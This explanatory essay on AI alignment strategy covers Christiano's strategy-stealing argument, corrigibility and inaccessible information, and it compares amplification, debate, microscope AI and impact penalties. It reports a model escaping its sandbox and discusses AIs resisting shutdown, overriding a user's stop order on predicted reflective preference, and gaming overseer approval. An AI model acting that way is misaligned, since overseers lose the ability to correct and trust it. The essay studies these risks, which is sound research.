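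The choice between the direct and obedient approaches depends on how far one trusts today's designers compared with future humanity. Suppose either kind of AI would secure 99% of the influence. Let $p$ be the probability that designers get the values right in advance, and $q$ the probability that people who keep their influence eventually use it well. If failure is worth nothing in both cases, the direct approach is worth $0.99p$ and the obedient one $0.99q$. This comparison is crude because both outcomes come in degrees. Christiano's preference for obedience amounts to a belief that $q$ is larger, but someone who thinks people will squander the influence, or fall for a clever ideology, may reasonably think $p$ is larger.

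The two approaches are closer than they look, because an aligned AI also tries to find out what is right if its user wants to know. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defines alignment to exclude correcting the AI's moral and psychological errors, because Christiano considers those problems much less urgent and thinks they probably call for very different techniques. A user could still ask an obedient AI to spend years studying ethics, and then decide what to do with the results.

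Obedience is still hard to train, even if it avoids the question of values. Christiano considers rewarding an AI for keeping humans in control, and concludes that this looks unworkable. Overseers can tell whether people appear to be in control and feel that they are, but they can't easily tell whether people have accurate information or whether machines are faithfully carrying out their instructions. An AI that learned to maximise the appearance of human control would take the real control for itself. Rewarding good outcomes instead would require people to evaluate whole worlds in the distant future, which he also considers unworkable. Rather than rely on scoring results, he hoped in 2018 to train AI to avoid bad behaviour as such, and his leading candidate for a definition of "bad" was "incorrigible".

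This weakens one argument for aiming at obedience, though the main one remains. Both kinds of AI would need a training method that nobody yet had, but a designer aiming at human values would also need to know what those values are.

Two separate disputes are about whether an AI can defer to its user and still plan as well as its rivals, and whether good values are themselves a disadvantage.

### Restraining rivals instead of matching them

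Step 3 would be unnecessary if the majority could restrain the minority, and Christiano grants that it sometimes can. For example, people can keep most of their property without being better at burglary than burglars.

The growth model gives a rough idea of how much the unaligned AI would have to be restrained. With a one-point gap in growth rates, its resources double relative to the humans' about every 69 years. If people found and shut down half of its assets that often, its share of resources would never get far above 1 or 2%. With a ten-point gap, they would have to do so about every seven years. Policing can therefore make up for the aligned AI being less capable, and a majority that polices better can accept a larger alignment tax. But the majority has to find the assets first, and the human groups have to keep using the weaker, aligned AI in the meantime.

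Nobody has tried to police an unaligned AI that owns 1% of the world. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns companies that want to slow down for safety while their competitors may keep going. It bears mainly on Christiano's worry that people will give up on aligned AI if it leaves them too far behind.

Some of that evidence supports him. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out safeguards that the company must add as its models become more capable. In version 3.0, from February, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that takes safety seriously enough to make such a pledge decided that the drawbacks of keeping it unconditionally were too great.

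But companies also slowed down on their own. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

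These decisions show that companies sometimes resist competitive pressure. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a lasting handicap, because each followed a specific failure that was bad for OpenAI as well as for everyone else. Shelving a release also needn't slow research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's proposals, expected research to continue while companies held new capabilities back from the public.

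### Slowing down together

Amodei's September essay proposes collective restraint. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Those in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter that calls for coordination. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

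In the growth model, if everyone slows by the same amount, the gap between them is still zero. The alignment tax then becomes a common delay, but it is still a handicap against competitors who aren't bound to slow down.

His follow-up is a useful test because it involves both a one-off delay and a recurring one. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also promised not to use any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones for the first 14 days. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), but Anthropic hasn't adopted that on its own.

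If a new generation of AI takes six months to build and a waiting period adds its full length to each cycle, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 7%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 25% to 33%. These are upper limits, since people and older models keep working during the wait. Three 14-day waits equal the one-off six-week delay, so from the fourth wait onwards the recurring rule causes more total delay. Anthropic accepted the one-off delay and the short recurring wait by itself, but wants a law to impose the long recurring wait on everybody. A company worried about compounding handicaps would behave in roughly this way.

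Other explanations are possible. Anthropic calls the 14-day rule an experiment and may lengthen it. But the benefit lost by waiting longer seems large, since The Straits Times also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the concession is close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than slow down a little. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

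Outsiders also can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. According to the post, Anthropic had already told prospective investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the author believes some delay did happen. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence.

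Hours later, OpenAI answered the same problem with *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) explains that AI companies would agree on these limits among themselves, and that the limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI argued that without shared standards, a company that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same. But its proposal names nobody to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the agreement. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between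 companies.

Evaluators inside the companies could check such promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit them, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says that neither is giving them the full access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He still welcomes the evaluators. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns competition. If it were his only objection, a reliable agreement would resolve it.

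A reliable agreement doesn't look close. According to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. There has been some progress since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, and notes that a White House accord with AI companies recommended steps such as embedded evaluators. But a hotline would not limit the speed of development.

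Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated companies racing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves existing shares, which benefits whoever is ahead. That would be humanity in the 99-to-1 case, but among companies it would be the one proposing the rule, so its rivals have a reason to refuse.

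So the objection is right in principle, but in 2026 the restraint it relies on was neither verifiable nor broad enough to replace competitive AI. How large an alignment tax people can bear depends on how quickly that changes. Developers have shown they will sometimes accept a delay of weeks, but an alignment scheme that made every generation of AI a quarter slower to build would probably need legal force. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei himself as saying that law is the only way to ensure widespread compliance.

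## Whether an AI that defers to its user can match a long-term planner

An obedient AI lets people keep their influence while they decide how to use it, but it first has to win that influence against rivals that don't defer to anyone. In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that a single AI may not be able to do both.

People make mistakes that an ideal planner wouldn't. They may care too little about the distant future, overlook resources that will matter later, or fail to follow a complicated strategy. An AI that respects its user's judgement on these things repeats her mistakes. An equally intelligent AI that understood her real goals and planned for them directly would do much better. So would an unaligned AI planning for its own goal, and it could exploit her errors too. Wei Dai saw "a fundamental tension" between respecting a user's short-term preferences and succeeding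 in the long run. He wanted Christiano to describe what a human and an AI would actually do when they match a rival's strategy.

If he is right, the problem is worse than an ordinary alignment tax, because the property that keeps influence flexible also stops people from gaining enough of it.

### Handing over every move

Christiano initially answered that the user only needs to suspect that other agents are collecting better resources than her AI is, even if she doesn't know which resources are valuable. Her AI would then do better, in her view, by copying those agents, and an AI that understands this argument would do so.

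Wei Dai replied with an example from chess. Someone playing a superhuman program may know that it is taking better positions and still not know what to play. She can only respond by handing all her decisions to an AI of her own. That AI would have to aim directly at winning and ignore her ideas about how to win.

The example shows convincingly that an AI that defers to a weak player on each move will play like a weak player. It is less convincing about deferring on aims, because a player who delegates every move can still decide whether to play, stop the game and keep the prize.

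But chess makes this kind of delegation unusually safe, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the result is known within hours. An AI competing for long-run influence might do something that looks terrible, like giving away a queen in chess. Its user can't wait for the final outcome to learn whether the AI was working for her, so she needs another way to distinguish a good sacrifice from a betrayal.

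### What "short-term" was supposed to mean

When Wei Dai restated his objection, Christiano said that by a short-term preference he meant something more like making money and ensuring that the user stays in control of the resulting company and its profits than an instruction like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." He thought "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" would be better still. On this reading, the chess player's short-term preference is to win and keep the prize, and the AI can choose the moves.

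Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's meaning had shifted, because his earlier writing described three much more modest kinds of AI. One takes the action its user would most approve of, and another takes the action its user would tell it to take. The third learns the user's immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without causing new ones. Wei Dai worried that Christiano meant narrow preferences when he argued that his AI would be safe, and broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive.

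This is a serious charge, because neither reading gives both benefits. A person can check the work of an AI that books appointments, but such an AI won't outplan anybody. An AI told to acquire flexible influence might outplan people, but almost anything could count as a step towards influence, so the instruction rules out very little. Christiano later acknowledged that one of his earlier posts had used "narrow" to mean "short-term", and apologised for the confusion. He didn't think the ambiguity hid an important problem, and expected the big problems with his proposal to be elsewhere.

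### An overseer smarter than the AI it trains

His next reply was that the three modest designs were meant as candidates for one step of iterated distillation and amplification, a training method that Christiano proposed, and not as the finished AI. In the amplification step, many copies of an AI work on a problem together, so that the group is more capable than any single copy. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI to imitate the group, or to win its approval, while taking much less computation to run. Copies of the new AI then form the next group, and the process repeats.

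The AI that people eventually deploy has learned from an overseer smarter than itself. According to Christiano, this overseer's valuations of resources reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources will be helpful, so a user's ignorance need not hold her AI back. Christiano agreed that an AI trained only to learn immediate aims probably wouldn't be both aligned and competitive.

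This answers Wei Dai if amplification works, meaning that the group becomes smarter and stays on the user's side. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) disputes both. Yudkowsky calls such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules that produce Chinese answers. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese although the man doesn't, so the man can't make it order the dinner he wants. In the same way, a group of well-meaning agents who each work for a day and pass messages might produce a plan that none of them understands, and their good intentions would then have no effect on it.

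Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that requires a grasp of calculus. He asked how a series of agents could invent it if each starts the day knowing only arithmetic and reaches algebra by the evening. Christiano replied that specific pressures in how systems optimise make them unaligned, and that he hoped to add capability without adding those pressures. He agreed that a group of aligned agents can still carry out an unaligned computation. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how much thinking can be split into small pieces, and he wanted to settle that by experiment.

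Such a group also has to be fast. Christiano agreed that a scheme would be unacceptable if it slowed AI down a millionfold, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would leave it "almost totally doomed". An AI therefore can't have many copies of itself deliberate before every decision. It has to learn most of the overseer's judgement in training and apply it with little computation.

### Whose opinion the AI acts on

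Christiano also said that he meant preferences-on-reflection, not what users say they want now. He argued that corrigibility makes no sense otherwise. A corrigible AI is supposed to keep its user in control, but she may be unable to tell whether she is in control, so satisfying her present opinion isn't enough. Similarly, she can want her AI to gather useful resources without knowing which ones they are.

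This confused several readers. One of them, Issa Rice, listed six ways in which a preference can be "short" or "long". The table applies his list to a single plan, in which an AI forecasts that an obscure metal will become scarce in ten years and considers whether to buy a stock of it for its user now. The last column gives the meaning Christiano said he intended.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
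|---|---|---|---|
| When the outcome occurs | Owning the metal this month | Being richer in ten years | Short |
| What the AI assesses | Whether she would favour this purchase | Which plan best achieves a fixed goal | Short |
| How much she has thought | Her opinion today | Her opinion after studying the forecast | Long |
| How far the AI searches | Obvious investments | Investments that only a deep search finds | Neither; this is a matter of skill |
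| What the AI is attached to | Whatever she wants | The particular things she happens to want | Neither; a separate question |
| How she can check the plan | She understands the reasons | She can only evaluate it, with help from other AIs | Neither |

The researcher Abram Demski thought the first row led to absurd results. Even on reflection, people enjoy junk food and avoid it only because of its later effects, so an AI that cared only about near outcomes would serve it to them. Christiano answered that he meant preferences about what happens soon, which depend partly on what it leads to. For example, the user prefers to own the metal this month because it will be scarce in ten years. The AI therefore still has to plan for the long term when it works out what she would prefer it to do next.

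Suppose the user has told the AI not to waste money on metals. An AI that serves her stated preferences obeys, and a rival gets the bargain. An AI that serves her preferences-on-reflection considers whether she would say the same after seeing the forecast. Usually it can show her the forecast, and if she changes her mind, it can buy the metals without overruling her. The difference between the two AIs matters in practice when there is no time to ask her or when the forecast is too complicated to explain.

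She can understand the case for buying if the metal comes from one mine that is about to close, but probably not if the forecast depends on thousands of interacting trends. She may still be able to evaluate that forecast. Wei Dai defined understanding a plan as grasping its rationale in one's own mind, with or without help. Evaluating a plan means taking part in a procedure that returns a score for it. She might ask several AIs to check different parts of the forecast and look for errors in each other's work, then buy if the result is favourable.

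Wei Dai pointed out that an AI restricted to plans its user understands can't match a superhuman strategy, so he guessed that Christiano must be allowing plans that the user only evaluates. Christiano didn't fully commit to this reading. He said that humans with AI help are one reasonable way to capture preferences-on-reflection, but don't define them.

Assisted evaluation is the best answer to the chess example. The player can't see why her AI gave up its queen, but she can use other programs to find out that the position is winning, which gives her evidence about the move before the game ends. The method requires the evaluating programs to be honest and to know enough. It fails for inaccessible information, which an AI has but its overseers can't check or train it to report reliably.

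Wei Dai's objection therefore succeeds against an AI that follows stated preferences, or that acts only on plans its user understands. It doesn't rule out an AI that acts on plans the user would endorse after evaluating them well, though such an AI may sometimes act against what the user says.

### When the user orders a shutdown

The word "corrigible" had an older and narrower meaning. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply it to an AI that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist being shut down or modified. Wei Dai quoted their longer definition, which has four requirements:

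- The AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) has the same title but uses the word "in the broadest possible sense". His corrigible AI helps him find out whether he built the right AI, stay informed, make better decisions, and acquire resources and keep control of them. When its overseer presses the off button, it turns off because that is what the overseer prefers. He thought this would be easy to learn, since even with a crude model of people, an AI can predict that someone who presses the off button wants it to stop.

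An AI usually behaves the same way under either sense. Its behaviour differs when it predicts that its user would withdraw an order if she thought about it longer. Suppose she panics at the size of the metal purchase and orders the AI to shut down before the deal closes, and the AI calculates that she will regret the order. An AI that is corrigible in the sense of Soares and his co-authors shuts down anyway. An AI that serves her preferences-on-reflection may keep running and, as Wei Dai observed, would do so whether or not its calculation was correct.

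Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible. He expected that if an AI understood people well and was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right, its decisions not to be corrigible would be right on average. This puzzled Rice, who pointed out that reflection leads people to disagree with their earlier selves, so an AI that sides with the later self will often make the present one unhappy. Christiano replied that what mattered was a person's "actual preferences", and that idealised reflection was only the best available stand-in for them. It could fail, for instance, if a person's reflective self turned out to be selfish and opposed to what she values now.

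Being right on average is not very reassuring here, because wrongly refusing is much worse than wrongly obeying. If the AI wrongly obeys, its user loses a good investment, but if it wrongly refuses, she loses the ability to correct that mistake and any later ones. Christiano makes a version of this argument in a 2017 post, where he warns that when an AI infers its overseer's values slightly differently from what the overseer would conclude on reflection, the two can become adversaries. An AI that obeys only when it thinks its user's reflective self would agree seems to have the same weakness.

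Wei Dai added that learning to be corrigible isn't enough if the AI defers to what its user would want on reflection. It also has to learn how she would want to reflect, and start from an accurate picture of the right person. Otherwise it could correctly learn that she wants a corrigible AI today but wrongly conclude that she wouldn't want one on reflection. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way the approach was likely to fail was by producing an AI that wasn't trying to.

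### What it would cost to enforce obedience

Christiano suggested that people might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases "for robustness reasons", even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection, but he didn't estimate how much this would disadvantage them. The strategy-stealing standard counts only influence that users can still direct, so an AI that wrongly refuses an order lowers its users' score even if its investments do well. An enforced off switch therefore has both a benefit and a drawback under the standard.

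On a rough calculation, people could lose little by sometimes switching off their AIs wrongly. Suppose they would grow their resources by 5% a year, but wrongly switch off their AIs for one week each year and make no progress during that week. They lose about 0.1 percentage points of growth. In the earlier growth model, a gap of that size reduces their share from 99% to about 97% over 1,000 years. The off switch is then worth having if it makes people more than about two percentage points less likely to lose everything to AIs that wrongly refuse orders. A reduction that large seems plausible, especially if many groups train their AIs the same way and all the AIs share the same error.

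A veto over plans could reduce users' share far more. If users approve only what they personally understand, and this removes a fifth of their growth, they grow one percentage point slower and their share falls to about 40% after 500 years. So an AI that always stops when told could meet the standard, but one that waits for its user to understand each plan would probably fail.

The calculation spreads the harm of mistaken shutdowns evenly over time, but a hostile rival would try to frighten or deceive the user into switching off her AI just before an attack, when losing a single day could matter more than all the weeks lost over centuries. Designers could make this harder by requiring several people to agree to a shutdown, or by having a second AI take over. Both measures depend on who has the power to shut the AI down. Christiano noted that "corrigible" always means corrigible by someone,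 who could be a particular physical human.

Obedience may also make an AI's promises less credible. A commenter on Christiano's *Corrigibility* asked whether corrigibility prevents AIs from cooperating. If people can override any commitment their AI makes, other AIs can't trust that AI more than they trust those people. Unaligned AIs that can bind themselves to agreements could then make deals that corrigible AIs can't. One reply treated binding agreements as a separate problem. If people can bind themselves in some other way, they can do so and then delegate the work to a corrigible AI. The discussion also raised the possibility of a treaty-enforcing AI that a judiciary could correct but neither party could, though building the judiciary would remain a problem.

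### Making correction the only goal

The alignment researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's primary objective. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that other approaches have tended to treat corrigibility as a constraint on some further goal, such as making the world good, and that this goal gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Under his proposal, developers would reward a model for behaviour such as being willing to shut itself down or surrender power. Harms also rejects Christiano's expectation that corrigibility will emerge by itself in an AI trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

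In the metal example, Harms's AI would have no separate interest in completing the purchase, so it would have no reason to resist the order to stop. It could still find the metal, explain the forecast and buy when told to. Its user could also give it Christiano's broad instruction to acquire flexible influence, let it choose the moves and interrupt it whenever she liked. It would fall behind an unaligned rival when she rejected good advice or took too long to decide. Wei Dai's objection therefore applies to this design too, and how far the AI falls behind depends on how well its user can evaluate advice she doesn't understand.

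Nobody knows how large that loss would be. Harms says essentially no empirical work has followed his proposal, including benchmarks, training runs or papers that test it. An informative experiment would take two copies of one model and train only one to accept interruption and submit its plans for evaluation. Researchers could then have both compete over a long simulated period and see whether the gap between them widens as the plans become too complicated for the overseers to understand. But a simulation ends with a score everyone can read, so it wouldn't show whether overseers can recognise a betrayal when the result is centuries away.

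## Which alignment proposals fail the standard

Developers can reward an AI only for results that somebody can check. If some of the knowledge that helps an AI gain influence can't be checked, an unaligned AI may be able to use it when an aligned one can't. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes this problem, which accounts for most of the ways alignment proposals fail the standard.

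### Knowledge that nobody can reward

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Developers can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can observe her thoughts, so developers can't use the same method to train it to report them.

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model picks it up automatically while learning something they can check. For example, if a model predicted tomorrow by simulating physics accurately, the same simulation might also predict next year. Everything else is inaccessible. People can read a bank statement but may not be able to tell how much money they really have. They can tell whether an argument is convincing, but perhaps not whether it is correct. Christiano doesn't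 know whether long-term predictions are accessible. Nobody can check them during training, so a model would have to learn to make them automatically, which he considers unreliable.

Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose developers reward correct answers where they can check, and consistent, plausible answers where they can't. One model that does well under this scheme translates its internal picture of Alice into words. Another predicts which answer the developers will like best and gives that one. Where the developers can check, they like the true answer best, so both models score equally well. The second may even be simpler, because it needs no extra machinery for translation.

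This matters for strategy-stealing because people can't use a good plan if they can't recognise it. If an unaligned AI has a plan to make paperclips, there may well be an equally effective plan to get humans what they want. But information about whether a plan leads to paperclips could be accessible even if information about whether it leads somewhere good is not. Developers could then end up with an AI that pursues the first plan and have no way to train one that pursues the second.

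Sticking to short-term aims doesn't avoid the difficulty, because people still have to know whether their position is improving. Christiano compares them to a company that makes every decision by A/B test, keeping whichever option scores better on something easy to measure. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. Even money, which looked easy to copy in the bank-account example, may be hard to measure. The owner can check the balance on her statement, but she also needs to know who controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend the money.

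Unaligned AI has an advantage here because almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to gather influence, whereas people need an AI to pursue one specific thing. For example, an AI that learned to maximise reward over 50 minutes might go on to maximise it over 50 years, which would give it such a reason.

In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai asked whether this was the same worry he had raised before, that users may not realise a resource is valuable. Christiano said it was similar and counted it as part of the alignment problem. If unaligned AIs recognise the resource's value and aligned ones don't, or can't connect it with what their users want, he wrote, "we've failed to build competitive aligned AI". This qualifies his 2019 answer that the overseer's valuations would reflect everything unaligned AIs know. He now agreed that a user's preferences-on-reflection depend on how good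 her situation really is, and that this may itself be inaccessible.

### A metal that nobody can value

A harder version of the metal example can be used to compare proposals. A rival's AI again forecasts that an obscure metal will become scarce in ten years, but this time no human can verify the forecast until the shortage arrives. The AI relies on a complicated intuition built from enormous amounts of data rather than on a few facts about mines, much as a programmer senses that some code will be hard to maintain. The rival buys the metal while it is cheap.

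The users' AI comes from the same technology, so suppose its network contains the same forecast. A proposal passes if the users also get their share of the metal, or something equally useful, and can still decide what to do with it.

Missing one bargain wouldn't matter much, but an AI that misses every such opportunity will grow more slowly than its rival year after year, and that kind of handicap eventually leaves people with almost nothing.

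### Imitating people and learning their immediate aims

An AI that imitates its user does what she would do. She wouldn't buy the metal, so the AI won't either, whatever its network has learned. Christiano said in 2019 that he didn't intend imitation to exceed the overseer's capabilities.

Such an AI might also take a lot of resources to build. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, he thinks it would be easier to build a Go program that beats the master Shuusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell apart from his.

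Inexact imitation is easier, but Yudkowsky thinks it could lose the safety that made the approach attractive. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Testing whether the program works is easy, but the program might also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person wouldn't add that, but a copy that merely passes for human offers no protection against side effects that humans can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but thought it implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it.

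Hubinger (2020) is more optimistic about training. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he thinks imitating human language could be a competitive way to train AI for intellectual work, though not for fine motor control. That would make the imitator cheaper to train but no more likely to buy the metal. The usual fix is to have the AI imitate something smarter than a person.

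Narrow value learning, in which the AI serves its user's immediate aims, has a similar limitation. The AI might find her a better price on the metal if she were already trying to buy it, but she isn't, and none of her immediate aims would lead the AI to it. Christiano agreed that the method probably isn't enough by itself, and he wanted to use it inside amplification.

Hubinger considers a related proposal, in which developers restrict the AI to one field of work. They train a model of what people reward in that field, train an agent to pursue that reward, and train the agent to halt in situations too unlike its training. A trading agent of this kind might halt when considering a huge bet on an obscure metal. Halting is a sensible safety measure, but it would tend to stop the agent in the cases where its judgement differs most from everyone else's.

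### Winning an overseer's approval

In approval-based training, the AI proposes actions and an overseer scores how good they look. People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves, so this method can produce better plans than imitation.

But an unaided overseer doesn't recognise that an obscure metal is a good purchase. She gives a low score to the AI's proposal to spend a large part of her money on it, which trains the AI to stop suggesting such purchases. The AI might instead learn to argue for the purchase so well that she approves, but she couldn't distinguish that AI from one that had learned to argue for worthless purchases.

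Hubinger points out that this kind of failure can stay hidden. Developers will notice that the AI is gaming its score if its bad ideas quickly prove useless, but if those ideas take years to fail, the AI will look more competitive than it is. With purchases like the metal, developers would have to wait ten years to find out which of the AI's recommendations were sound.

Christiano's fix is informed oversight, which he described in his replies to Yudkowsky. A smarter AI oversees the weaker one, and developers give the overseer some insight into how the weaker AI makes decisions. For instance, the weaker AI could share part of its network with another system that generates explanations. He considered this a hard problem. It also works only if the overseer can value the metal, so the proposal depends on where that overseer comes from.

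### Amplification and debate

Iterated amplification builds the smarter overseer out of many copies of the weaker AI. In the simplest version that Hubinger examines, the AI learns to imitate a person who answers questions with its help. With perfect training, the process would approach a huge tree of people consulting one another.

Such a system should be competitive if people can always break a hard task into easier ones, but Hubinger says it won't be if some tasks require a flash of insight that the tree can't reproduce. Valuing the metal is such a task. The tree would study the metal's known uses, mining costs and past prices, and would probably conclude that it was worth about what it costs.

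In debate, two copies of an AI argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and developers reward the winner, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. One debater could argue that a particular metal will be valuable, but if its opponent asked why, it could only report an intuition with a good track record. Hubinger notes that some positions may be harder to defend than others whether or not they are true, perhaps because the arguments for them are more complex.

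One theoretical result seems to favour debate. If each debater can question earlier copies of its opponent, arbitrarily strong debaters could convince a judge with modest computing power of the right answer to any problem in the complexity class NEXP. The comparable result for approval-based amplification covers only NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But no real debater is arbitrarily strong, so Hubinger thinks the practical difference could be minimal. The theorem also concerns well-defined mathematical problems, whereas the value of the metal depends on facts about the world that nobody can yet observe.

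In his 2020 essay, Christiano says it isn't very plausible that amplification or debate alone could keep working as AI grows more capable. Amplification will eventually fail to produce some knowledge, and the AI that learns from the amplified overseer won't acquire that knowledge either. Even so, he considers amplification the best concrete strategy to scale up, since it addresses other gaps between people and the AIs they train, such as differences in speed and experience.

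Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that, even if honest AI assistants could automate science, some kinds of knowledge may take much less computation to acquire by training a network to make predictions than by working out an explanation. For example, training an AI to explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take far more computation than training a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold. An amplified overseer that did more research might therefore come to understand the metal, but only by using so much more computation than its rival that it was no longer competitive.

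*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* identifies a different gap in ALBA, an early design of Christiano's. The essay describes his general approach as copying bad actors' expansion strategies while keeping one's own goals. But ALBA could align only systems that work by learning. If a rival's AI relied on search or logic that was hard to learn, ALBA's users would have no aligned equivalent. Christiano replied that learning is the dominant part of powerful AI and poses the harder safety problem, so researchers should solve it first. That priority is reasonable, but a scheme that meets the standard against rivals who rely on learning can still fail against those who use other methods.

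### Systems that only answer questions

An AI that only answers questions seems safer than an agent, but whether it mentions the metal depends on how developers trained it. If they rewarded answers that people find convincing, it may say the metal is nothing special, because that sounds most believable. Developers could instead score its predictions against what actually happens, but they don't have any ten-year results yet.

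In microscope AI, developers train a network to make predictions and use tools for examining its internal workings to verify that it isn't pursuing any goal. They then use the same tools to extract what it has learned, so people can act on that knowledge without asking the model anything. If the tools were good enough, people could find the forecast in the network and buy the metal themselves. Most other proposals have no comparable way to get at inaccessible information.

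The main drawback of microscope AI is that people have to make all the decisions. Hubinger thinks this might be acceptable for a few high-level choices, such as those of a chief executive, but not when there are so many small decisions that hiring people to make them would be too expensive. Microscope AI could help people plan metal purchases for the next decade, because they can make that decision slowly, but they would lose a contest that required thousands of decisions an hour. Hubinger suggests that people could use what they learn from microscope AI to build other, safer systems for such work.

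STEM AI works only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns enough about people to deceive them. It might identify the metal if the forecast depends on chemistry, but not if the forecast depends on what people will want to buy. Hubinger thinks STEM AI's inventions could be valuable enough to give its owners a decisive lead, which they could use to develop other kinds of aligned AI. STEM AI couldn't help with that research, because alignment requires thinking about humans.

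*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines how people might use predictive models safely, and considers whether this approach would be competitive if it worked as intended. A proposal fails this test if other AI systems would easily outcompete it. Systems that only answer questions can pass where decisions are few and slow, provided that people can extract the information the model has learned.

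### Limiting how much the AI does

An impact penalty lowers an AI's score when it makes large changes to the world. Developers hope the penalty will prevent disasters they didn't think to forbid.

The AI might incur little penalty for buying a small stock of the metal, but it would incur a large one for keeping up with a rival that was buying most of the supply, because control of a scarce resource is a large change. A penalty strong enough to deter harmful plans of that size would therefore also discourage the AI from gaining the influence that the standard requires. Designers could exempt influence that belongs to the user, but the overseer would then need to know who is really in control, and that information may be inaccessible too.

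A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits how hard an AI searches for the best action. It starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives the probability that, say, a person would choose each action. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction $q$ of the total probability. Then it picks one of those at random, weighted by $\gamma$. With $q = 0.01$, it chooses from the best 1% of what a person might do.

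This gives a guarantee about harms that nobody has listed. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the person. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

If people's ordinary actions are very safe and $q$ isn't too small, the quantilizer is fairly safe as well.

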